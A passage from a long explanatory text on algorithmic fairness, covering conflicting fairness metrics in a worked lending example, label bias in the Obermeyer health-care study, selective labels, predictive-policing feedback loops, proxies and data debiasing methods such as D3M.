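| Bad borrowers approved | 72 | 24 |
| Selection rate | 360 of 600 = 60% | 120 of 400 = 30% |
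| False positive rate | 72 of 240 = 30% | 24 of 280 = 8.6% |

The last two factors in the formula are the same for both groups. Only $p/(1-p)$ differs, at 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so the false positive rate is three and a half times as high in A as in B.

The lender could use a lottery to make the false positive rates match. It would approve about 67 of the 280 people it had refused in B, picked at random, and turn away about 7 of the 120 it had approved. B would then match A, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%, but precision in B would fall to 53%. A sensible lender would instead try to get better at telling good borrowers from bad ones in A, where the model does worse. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit of equalized odds, because the decision maker bears the losses from poor predictions and so has a reason to improve them.

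Even after the lottery, the selection rates would be 60% and 45%. A selection rate equals $p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$, so when both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which here is 30 points times 0.5, or 15 points. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, meaning that people who will default are as likely to get a loan as people who will repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a general version of this. If base rates differ, removing all information about the group from the features, both overall and among people with the same label, also removes everything that helps predict the label.

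Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for good borrowers in both groups, and the same average score for bad borrowers in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not avoid it. Chouldechova's formula has the same two exceptions. It also has a third for yes-or-no decisions, because a lender that never approves a bad loan has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

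The same pattern appears with more natural figures than the invented 80% ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, a calibrated score and a common threshold. Precision is similar, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%.

Some pairs of measures are compatible. The lender could randomly reject half of the 360 approved applicants in A, which would give both groups a selection rate of 30% and a precision of 80%. Demographic parity and predictive parity would both hold, but only 40% of A's good borrowers would get a loan, compared with 80% of B's. Someone who saw only the selection rates would miss this gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most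 need to see.

### The best available trade-offs

Closing a gap usually reduces the lender's profit. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) work out the smallest possible reduction. They consider every rule that can be built from a given set of features and keep those for which any fairer rule is less profitable and any more profitable rule is less fair. These rules form the Pareto frontier.

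They proved that every rule on the frontier compares a person's chance of repaying with a cutoff for her group. For selection rates the reasoning is simple. If a rule has no such cutoff, then somewhere it approves a person who is less likely to repay and refuses someone in the same group who is more likely to. Swapping the two leaves the group's selection rate unchanged and earns the lender more, so the original rule was not the best available. (The section on monitoring returns to separate cutoffs for groups.)

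Some of the best rules approve the people below a cutoff. This can happen when the fairness measure includes how a decision affects people, for instance by treating a loan as a harm to someone who will default. In one simulated example, much of the frontier consisted of rules that selected the less promising candidates in one group. Such a rule narrows the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. A lender that reports a gap of zero should therefore also report how each group fares.

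Wilms and Heitz also tested an existing fairness algorithm on US census records, using it to predict who earns more than $50,000. The algorithm had no access to the protected attribute. When they set it to keep the gap in selection rates small, it still approximately applied a different cutoff to each group, presumably by inferring the group from other features. A lender could therefore treat groups differently without intending to or noticing.

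The frontier could help a court decide whether the lender had a less discriminatory alternative, and estimating it requires only the distribution of repayment chances in each group. However, the theorem handles one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds, which involves two.

### What people consider fair

Mathematics alone does not determine which fairness measure to use, so researchers have asked people what they consider fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied whether people still want equality when the groups differ. They described a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7: one with 88% accuracy for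 both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. The 28 questions varied the accuracies and the amount of training data. Of 380 people who started, 85 finished and passed the quality checks.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal treatment. When the accuracies differed by ten points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it clearly above the 83% compromise, but its lead over the system with 88% accuracy for everyone was weaker. The preference for keeping the difference also weakened when the group with better results had 3 or 20 times as much data, perhaps because participants suspected that the extra data had caused the gap.

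This is only indirect evidence about base rates, because Tong and colleagues varied accuracy instead, fearing that participants would misread base rates. The participants also weren't typical members of the public, since most rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. It is odd, too, to prefer 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B over 88% for both, since the second option helps Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the original figures, but some may have doubted that the better system was possible.

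Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States and assigned each to one of four scenarios. In the mortgage scenario, 75% of those asked to choose between accuracy and fairness favoured accuracy, and 43% accepted strong bias to get it. The share favouring accuracy ranged from 68% for hiring to 80% for prison sentences. But the biased system favoured brunettes, and people might tolerate that more readily than bias towards one ethnic group.

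Other studies found support for some kind of equality. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) found that 66.7% of participants supported equalized odds for screening families, 43.3% supported demographic parity and 41.7% wanted the system to ignore the sensitive attribute. Luo and colleagues let 26 people without AI expertise set the rules for a credit model. Participants wanted to protect far more features than the law does and chose different measures for different features. They would accept only smaller gaps than experts usually do, and some invented new measures.

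These answers depend heavily on what the researchers asked and on what people believed had caused the gap. A lender can't rely on a survey to choose the measure, but the answers suggest that applicants will want to know why the groups differ as well as which measure the lender picked.

### Explaining the choice to applicants

For this lender, equal opportunity is a sensible main target. It protects the people with the best grievance, those who would have repaid, and it doesn't require loans that are likely to fail. The lender should still publish its selection rates, because European courts would look at them in a case of indirect discrimination and because the repayment records may themselves be unfair. A statement to applicants could read:

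> We test our lending model on past loans. Among people who repaid, it would have approved 70% in group A and 60% in group B. We think people who repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group, so we are working to reduce this gap to 5 percentage points or less. We do not aim to approve the same share of each group. Our model would approve 50% of group A and 25% of group B. In our records, 60% of borrowers in group A repaid and 30% in group B. Our own past treatment of customers may have caused part of that difference, and we are investigating it. These figures do not explain the decision on your application. You can ask us for the reasons and for a person to review it.

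The second paragraph will worry the lender's lawyers, because a refused applicant from B could use it in court. The 5-point limit also needs a reason. Participants like those in Luo and colleagues' study might want a stricter one, but with only 120 good borrowers in B, the gap can easily move by 5 points by chance.

In addition to the public statement, the lender should keep a fuller record for auditors, with the formula, the loans used, the results on all five measures, the reasons for rejecting the other four, and the names of the people who made the decision. The record should also include objections from people the model affects. *EARN Fairness* (2024) offers a procedure for collecting them, which its developers tried with 18 potential credit applicants. Each person learned about the measures and stated a preference alone. The group then reviewed the definitions and negotiated a shared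 choice.

The lender should also check that applicants understand the statement. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) tested people's understanding of fairness definitions in hiring by explaining the definitions in plain language and then scoring answers to questions about them. The lender could ask readers whether the statement means the lender will approve the same share of applicants from each group. If many of them answer yes, the lender needs to rewrite the statement's second paragraph.

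## How training data carries and reinforces inequality

Four of the five fairness measures compared above depend on knowing who repaid, so they are only as reliable as the lender's records. Demographic parity does not use repayment data, but the lender still trains its model on that data. High accuracy does not protect against bad records, because accuracy only measures how well the model matches them. A faithful explanation does not help much either, because it describes a model fitted to the same records. An auditor therefore has to find out how the records were produced.

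### Labels that record past prejudice

Sometimes the label is a person's decision. An employer that trains a model on its past interview invitations gets a model that imitates its recruiters, including their prejudices. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a well-known experiment on such prejudice, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. Candidates with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than equally educated and experienced candidates with Black-sounding names.

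Suppose an employer's records contain 100 equally good résumés from each of two groups, and recruiters invited 15 candidates from one group and 10 from the other. A model that predicts a 15% chance of an invitation for the first group and 10% for the second is perfectly calibrated. A model that reproduced every invitation would also satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, because both measures use the recruiters' choices as the standard for who deserved an interview. Of these measures, only demographic parity would show the gap. Deleting names from the résumés may not help, because other features can act as proxies for group membership.

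The 2004 experiment also found that a better résumé helped White candidates substantially and Black candidates much less. In a model trained on such decisions, an extra qualification could raise a Black applicant's score by less than a White applicant's. A faithful counterfactual explanation would then show that the Black applicant must improve her résumé more than the White applicant to get the same interview.

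Language models can pick up prejudice from ordinary text, without any hiring labels. It is hard to guess from history which groups they will favour. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit with over 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models scored Black men too low and Black women too high. In their own tests, six small models rated how well jobs suited otherwise identical candidates. Non-White candidates got lower scores when the job advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

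To check labels for prejudice, an auditor can first ask whether they reflect events or opinions. A missed payment is an event, while an interview invitation or a supervisor's rating reflects an opinion. For opinions, the auditor can give the people who assign the labels two copies of the same record that differ only in the name. A difference between the labels the two copies receive is direct evidence of prejudice.

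### A target that stands in for something else

A label can measure the wrong thing even when it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the classic case, American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

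The researchers had the software's scores and inputs, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated these predicted costs as a measure of need.

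Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

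Both findings can be true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and to strained relations between Black patients and doctors.

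To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved the 46.5% share, though people often quote it as the result of fixing the software. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and examined the top 3% of patients under each.

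| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, which was the programme's purpose.

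Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

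An explanation could have exposed this problem or hidden it. If the hospital had told a patient that her predicted costs were low, she or her doctor could have asked why the decision depended on costs. Nobody would have had a reason to ask if the hospital had described the same prediction as low need. A faithful explanation should therefore state what the model predicts as well as which features it uses.

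Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) later found a partial remedy for organisations that can't replace a bad target. In one experiment in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, they used an artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They kept cost as the target but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs, cutting the number of features from 150 to 128. With the smaller model, they identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

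Courts use arrests as a stand-in for offences, but information that helps a model predict arrests can make it worse at predicting offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. But the same policing makes a future arrest more likely. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, including it in the model improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of offences. The researchers also prove a general rule for models that are linear in the feature concerned. Holding the other features fixed, if a feature is positively related to the recorded target (here, arrests) and negatively related to the true outcome (offences), or the reverse, leaving it out gives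 better predictions of the true outcome.

Replacing cost with recorded illness does not fully solve the problem, because a diagnosis also depends on seeing a doctor. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much diagnosis records miss among 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every participant whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. Of the people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the disease. The equivalent figures were 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

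They then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. When the models could pick 10% of those people, the one trained on diagnosis records found 32% of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes-range values, while the one trained on blood tests found 89%. However, the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had such values. Part of the ethnic difference may also reflect how the blood marker behaves in different populations. The recording gap was reversed for anaemia, which doctors recognised more often in non-white patients and in the most deprived.

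An auditor should therefore check the target against a better measure, separately for each group. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends doing this before deployment and says that comparing insurance claims with clinical data would have revealed the problem in the care-management software. This check can use a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

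Explanations can also help by showing which features influence a model most. If those features have nothing to do with the model's stated purpose, it is probably predicting something else. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are signs that someone uses a lot of health care.

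### Groups with few or poor records

A learning algorithm usually reduces the total number of mistakes, so the larger group has more influence on the rule it learns. Suppose steady employment is a good sign that a borrower will repay in group A, the larger group, but many reliable borrowers in group B do seasonal work. If requiring three years in one job prevents 50 mistakes in A and causes 20 in B, the total falls by 30 and the algorithm adopts the requirement.

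Small groups also make unfairness hard to measure. The lender's true positive rates are 70% in A and 60% in B, based on 360 and 120 good borrowers. The standard error of a rate $p$ among $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which gives 2.4 points for A and 4.5 for B. Combining the two gives a 95% margin of about 10 points on the difference between them. The 10-point gap that the lender has promised to reduce could really be close to zero, or close to 20.

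Unbalanced data also makes explanations worse. If most people with the applicant's income belong to group A, the averages behind a SHAP value mainly describe group A. Popoola and Sheppard trace how unbalanced data leads to unequal recourse, and cite a study that found explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities.

Training data can also include plenty of records about a group but lack the relevant facts. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. They did not have the platform's risk score, so they built their own model from the same features, without race or sex. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and at least 8.3% on loans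 to every other racial group. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

On these figures, Black borrowers paid less for loans than their risk implied, and women paid more. Coots and colleagues suggest that the model's features might not capture help from family and friends in a crisis, though they can't tell whether that is the cause. Adding race and sex to their model removed the error, but US law forbids lenders from using them. The audit had to infer race and sex from names and other data, and it covers only loan prices, not whom the platform refused. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that bad data always harms the group with the longer history of discrimination.

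Similar weaknesses exist in medicine. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites models for predicting intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks that were less accurate for poorer patients.

An auditor can distinguish the two problems by plotting predicted against actual repayment for each group. If the points for B scatter erratically, there are probably too few records, and collecting more will help. If they lie consistently above or below the line where predicted and actual repayment are equal, the features probably miss something or mean something different in B, and more records of the same kind won't fix that.

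### Outcomes seen only for people who were accepted

A lender has repayment records only for people who got a loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The paper also cites research showing that tests on approved loan applicants misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

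Training data can be missing many more outcomes than it contains. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lender, that includes outcomes for 53,367 loans but none for 337,277 rejected applications.

Suppose the invented lender accepted 400 applicants from group B, of whom 120 repaid, and refused another 600. Based on the file, the base rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, to 72%, if all of them would have.

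To narrow the range, someone has to assume how different the refused applicants are. Mansouri limits the difference with a number $\Gamma$. If $p$ is the share of accepted people who repaid, the share $p_0$ of similar refused people who would have repaid must satisfy

$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \le p_0 \le \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, refused people would have repaid exactly as often as similar accepted people. With $\Gamma = 2$, their odds of repaying could be anywhere from half to twice those of similar accepted people. If we treat everyone in B as similar, a $p$ of 30% and a $\Gamma$ of 2 put $p_0$ between 18% and 46%, so the base rate for all 1,000 applicants lies between 23% and 40%. The lender can't work out $\Gamma$ from its own loan file, and more loans chosen the same way wouldn't help, because they would leave out the same people.

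Lenders often use accepted applicants' repayment to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the underlying assumption in 2004 and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses a model to predict the unseen labels, to measure fairness for all applicants and not only the accepted ones. The reliability of that measurement depends on how well the model predicts those labels.

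Finding out the actual outcomes is better, and the lender doesn't have to do it for everyone. In an experiment, Mansouri hid the outcomes of loans whose repayment was known, then recovered the ones that mattered most for judging a model's large errors. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty they had caused, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random.

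Even the selection rates of 50% and 25% leave out refused applicants, because the lender computed them on people who already had loans. If the lender kept the refused applications, it should run the model on those too.

An auditor can check for selective labels by comparing how many people in each group applied with how many have an outcome on file. If a lender approved 80% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B in the past, it has outcomes for a much smaller share of B's applicants. Some explanations given to applicants from B would then describe a score based on data from very few people like them.

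### Feedback from decisions into new data

Decisions also determine which records the next model will learn from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have 60 records from the first and 40 from the second. Each patrol goes to the district with more records, and police record only the crime that a patrol sees. All of the next 100 records therefore come from the first district, which then has 160 of 200, or 80%. After another 100, it has 260 of 300, or 87%. The data seem to support the original decision more strongly as records accumulate, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

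In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a gentler rule, which sends each patrol to a randomly chosen district, with probability proportional to the district's records. If two districts start with 60 and 40 records, the first gets 60% of patrols on average and so supplies about 60% of new records. Its long-run share is a random draw from the distribution $\text{Beta}(60, 40)$, which averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. On average, the rule neither worsens nor corrects the initial error.

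Small real differences cause more trouble. If a patrol finds crime with probability $\lambda_1$ in the first district and $\lambda_2$ in the second, and they have $n_1$ and $n_2$ records, the chance that the next record comes from the first is

$$\frac{n_1\lambda_1}{n_1\lambda_1+n_2\lambda_2}.$$

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in the first district and 11% in the second. If the first district has 60 records and the second has 40, the chance that the next record comes from the first is 57.7%. This is slightly below the first district's current share of 60%, so its share tends to fall, and the same is true at every later share. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to the second district, though a fair division would give the first about 48%.

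They also simulated two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it. PredPol, commercial software that Los Angeles police used at the time, also failed to settle at the right proportions in their simulations.

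Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the records from places that the police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one of two equal districts, 100 incidents might split 90 to 10. Keeping a tenth of the records from the first district and nine tenths from the second leaves nine from each. This works only if every district gets some patrols. In the example where every patrol goes to the district with more records, the other district has no new records to keep. The analysis also assumes that patrols and residents notice crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues accept that the remedy may fail if they don't.

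Theory and simulation support this feedback loop better than observations of deployed systems do, though recent studies provide evidence for individual steps. In the diagnosis study by Jeong and colleagues, among participants with blood values in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had had the relevant test in the previous year already had a diabetes record, compared with 39% of those who had not. Some of those tests will have followed the diagnosis, but a model trained on such records still partly learns which people doctors have already examined. If doctors then test the people the model selects, the results become the next training data. This last step is an inference, because the study did not deploy its models.

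Hiring decisions can also pass one model's bias on to the next. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of AI that had racial preferences, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer that trains its next model on those decisions is largely training it on the old model's output. The lender would do much the same if it filled in refused applicants' outcomes with its model's guesses and then trained on them.

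To spot a feedback loop, an auditor needs to know which model or rule was in use when each record was added. If a group's share of new records changes soon after a new model is introduced, but its share of applicants stays the same, the model is probably affecting its own training data.

### Inspecting the lender's file

In the lender's file, 30% of the loans to group B were good, compared with 60% of those to group A. That gap is too large to be due to chance, because with 400 loans the margin of error on the 30% figure is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

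The auditor could begin by checking how the lender defines a bad loan. Suppose the payment histories show that branches serving group B marked a loan bad after one late payment, while those serving group A did so after three. If 40 of B's 280 bad loans would count as good under A's rule, B's share of good loans rises from 120 of 400 (30%) to 160 of 400 (40%). This check requires only the original payment histories and one rule for both groups.

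The next document to request is the lender's price list, because higher interest for B could have caused some of its defaults. Loans from a branch or year in which both groups paid the same rate would help test this. If B's repayment rate is much higher on those loans, and the borrowers are otherwise similar, the lender's pricing caused part of the repayment gap.

The group column may be wrong as well, particularly if the lender guessed ethnic origin from surnames and addresses. Suppose 40 of the 400 people in B really belong to A, and 24 of them repaid. Of the remaining 360, 96 repaid, or 27%. This error makes the gap between A and B look smaller than it is.

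The accuracy of the 30% figure also depends on whom the lender accepted. If the lender chose borrowers in B almost at random, the figure is about right for everyone in B who applied. If it chose only the most promising applicants, the figure is too high for the whole group, and if it systematically chose the worse ones, the figure is too low. The auditor can compare borrowers in A and B who only just met the old criteria. If those in B repaid more often, the lender had been stricter with B. Comparing all borrowers would not show this, because of the infra-marginality problem described earlier.

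Even if the 30% is right, the score may be wrong for B. The auditor should check what share of borrowers in B with scores near 50 repaid. If 60% did, their scores are too low and the lender is refusing good customers. If 40% did, their scores are too high, as Coots and colleagues found for Black borrowers, and the lender is approving people who will probably default.

None of these checks shows how the refused applicants would have done. Credit agencies may know whether some of them repaid loans elsewhere, but only for those whom another lender accepted, and on that lender's terms. The most direct evidence would come from approving a random sample of refused applicants. If the lender made 100 such loans in B and 30% were repaid, 70 would go bad. Assuming a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the lender's net loss would equal the profit on 40 good loans, and the estimated repayment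 rate would still have a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way. Defaulting would also harm the borrowers, so the loans should be small.

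## Choosing which data to train on

Once an auditor has found problems in the lender's file, the lender has to decide what to train its next model on. It can drop columns (features), drop rows (past borrowers), or collect new data. Each choice affects how the groups fare and which reasons the lender can later give an applicant.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness means deleting the column that records group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this approach ineffective because other data can act as proxies for group membership. A proxy can be a single feature, such as a name on a résumé, or a combination of features, such as all the pages in a browsing history.

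In practice, deleting the protected attribute can narrow the gap between groups, widen it or barely change it. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network with and without the attribute. On American census data, where the model predicts who earns over $50,000, deleting sex changed the gap in selection rates from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Deleting race from the COMPAS data narrowed the gap from 16.0 to 10.9 points. Deleting age from a set of German credit records widened it from 13.5 to 16.9 points, but that dataset has only 1,000 loans, so the change could be due to chance.

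Asking a language model to ignore the attribute works no better. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. On a ten-point scale, the female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender left the difference at 0.14. Removing the name almost eliminated the difference, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. Real résumés from men and women also differ in hobbies and other details that can reveal gender. One model, GPT-4o, refused to assess 42% of the résumés without names.

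Deleting the protected attribute also keeps it out of the stated reasons, even when decisions still depend on it. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes an invented company that lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. The rule doesn't mention sex. But at this company, women who give birth must take leave both before and after, and part-time men cannot take both. The exception therefore affects only women, and no part-time woman can qualify.

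If a woman asks why the company refused her, it could answer that she works part-time and took both kinds of leave. This is accurate but hides the broader reason that the rule refuses every woman who works part-time. Cooper and Bousdira prove that a rule that ignores sex can't have hidden reasons of this kind if a person's sex places no limits on their other features. In a loan file, sex usually makes other features more or less likely without strictly limiting them, so a purely logical test would miss most proxies and the lender has to measure them.

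### Measuring a proxy

The standard way to measure proxies is to try to predict group membership from the other features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) scores the predictions by their balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. A rate of 50% means the features reveal nothing about group membership, and 0% means they predict it perfectly. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because someone who guessed "A" for all 1,000 of the lender's borrowers would be right 60% of the time without using any features.

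Suppose 540 of the 600 people in A and 120 of the 400 in B live in the five postcodes from the earlier example. If we guess "A" for everyone in those postcodes and "B" for everyone else, we are wrong for 10% of A and 30% of B, so the balanced error rate is 20%.

This number limits how unequal the lender's decisions can be. Suppose a rule approves a share $a$ of group A and a share $b$ of group B. Someone who guesses "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused is wrong about $1-a$ of group A and $b$ of group B, which is a balanced error rate of $(1-a+b)/2$. If no guess based on the features can get below $\varepsilon$, then

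$$a - b \le 1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

With postcodes alone, the gap in selection rates could reach 60 points, which is what a rule that approved everyone in the five postcodes and nobody else would produce. Features with a balanced error rate of 45% would limit the gap to 10 points. However, approving 10% of A and nobody in B is also a 10-point gap, and it fails the American four-fifths test with a ratio of zero. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) makes the general point that a high balanced error rate does not rule out disparate impact.

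The lender should test its columns both individually and together. If three unrelated columns each identify the group correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. The lender should also try more than one prediction method, because a weak method can miss information that a better one would use.

A column can reveal a person's group without affecting the model's score, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tests the model's feature attributions instead of the raw features. If a second model can predict people's groups from their attributions, the first model is treating the groups differently. The tester needs to know people's groups to run this test, but the lending model doesn't.

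### When deleting a proxy backfires

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may expect developers to remove strong proxies. Removing postcodes is sensible if income and debts predict repayment almost as well without them. But using some proxies helps the group they identify.

Suppose 100 past borrowers had gaps in their employment. Fifty of them, all from group B, did seasonal work, and 30 of those 50 repaid. Of the other 50, 10 repaid. A model with a column for seasonal work scores the seasonal workers at 60 and approves them, and scores the others at 20 and refuses them. If the lender deletes the column and no other feature identifies seasonal workers, the model scores all 100 at 40 and refuses them. It then makes 40 mistakes on these borrowers instead of 30. If nothing else changes, the true positive rate in B falls from 60% to 35%, because 30 reliable borrowers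 lose their loans.

The reasons given to refused applicants get worse too. A seasonal worker would hear that gaps in her employment lowered her score. That accurately describes what the model did, but she can't control when seasonal work is available, and her real problem is that the model cannot distinguish her from people who keep losing jobs. Deleting postcodes can also shift their influence to a column such as years at the current address, which sounds more innocent in a refusal letter.

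Before deleting a column, the lender should retrain without it and compare the true positive rates in both groups. The lender could also keep the column but reduce what it reveals. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes training a separate adjuster for this, using group data that the deployed model never receives.

### Balancing and filtering records

Balancing means training on equal numbers of records from each group. The lender could keep a random 400 of its 600 borrowers in A to match the 400 in B. If it also wanted equal numbers of good and bad loans within each group, it could keep only 120 of each per group, because B has only 120 good loans. That would leave 480 of its 1,000 records. Balancing stops the larger group from dominating the rule, but a model trained on half the data is usually less reliable for everyone.

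Balancing can also change an applicant's explanation without changing her score. With 400 borrowers from each group and the same base rates, 360 of 800 loans are good, so the average score falls from 48 to 45. The applicant with a score of 32 is now 13 points below average instead of 16, so her SHAP values must add up to −13 instead of −16.

Filtering means removing bad records, such as duplicates or loans with the wrong label. This is safe when someone checks the records against the payment histories. Letting a model discard the records it predicts poorly is riskier, because unusual records often come from the smaller group.

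Researchers often study this problem with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Models tend to learn the background instead of the bird. The usual test is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports that a model trained on the easiest 10% of the photographs had an average accuracy of 93.9% but a worst-group accuracy of 39.9%.

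Keeping the hardest records sometimes weakens misleading patterns in the training data, but does not reliably help the worst-off group. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, which tested 5 ways of scoring difficulty on 10 datasets of images and text.

### Estimating the harm each record does

A more targeted approach is to estimate how each training record affects the worst-off group and delete the most harmful records. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early version for images and text. D3M has five steps.

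1. Train a model on all the records, then measure its average loss $\ell_g$ for each group $g$ in a separate validation set. The loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability.
2. Estimate how much each training record raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation record. Retraining without every record in turn would take too long, so D3M uses an approximation called TRAK. It compares how the two records would each push the model's internal settings, and averages the result over 100 models trained on random halves of the data.
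3. Average these estimates over the validation records in each group. This gives $\tau_{g,i}$, the effect of training record $i$ on group $g$.
4. Combine the effects into one score, giving more weight to groups with higher losses:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

5. Delete every record with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

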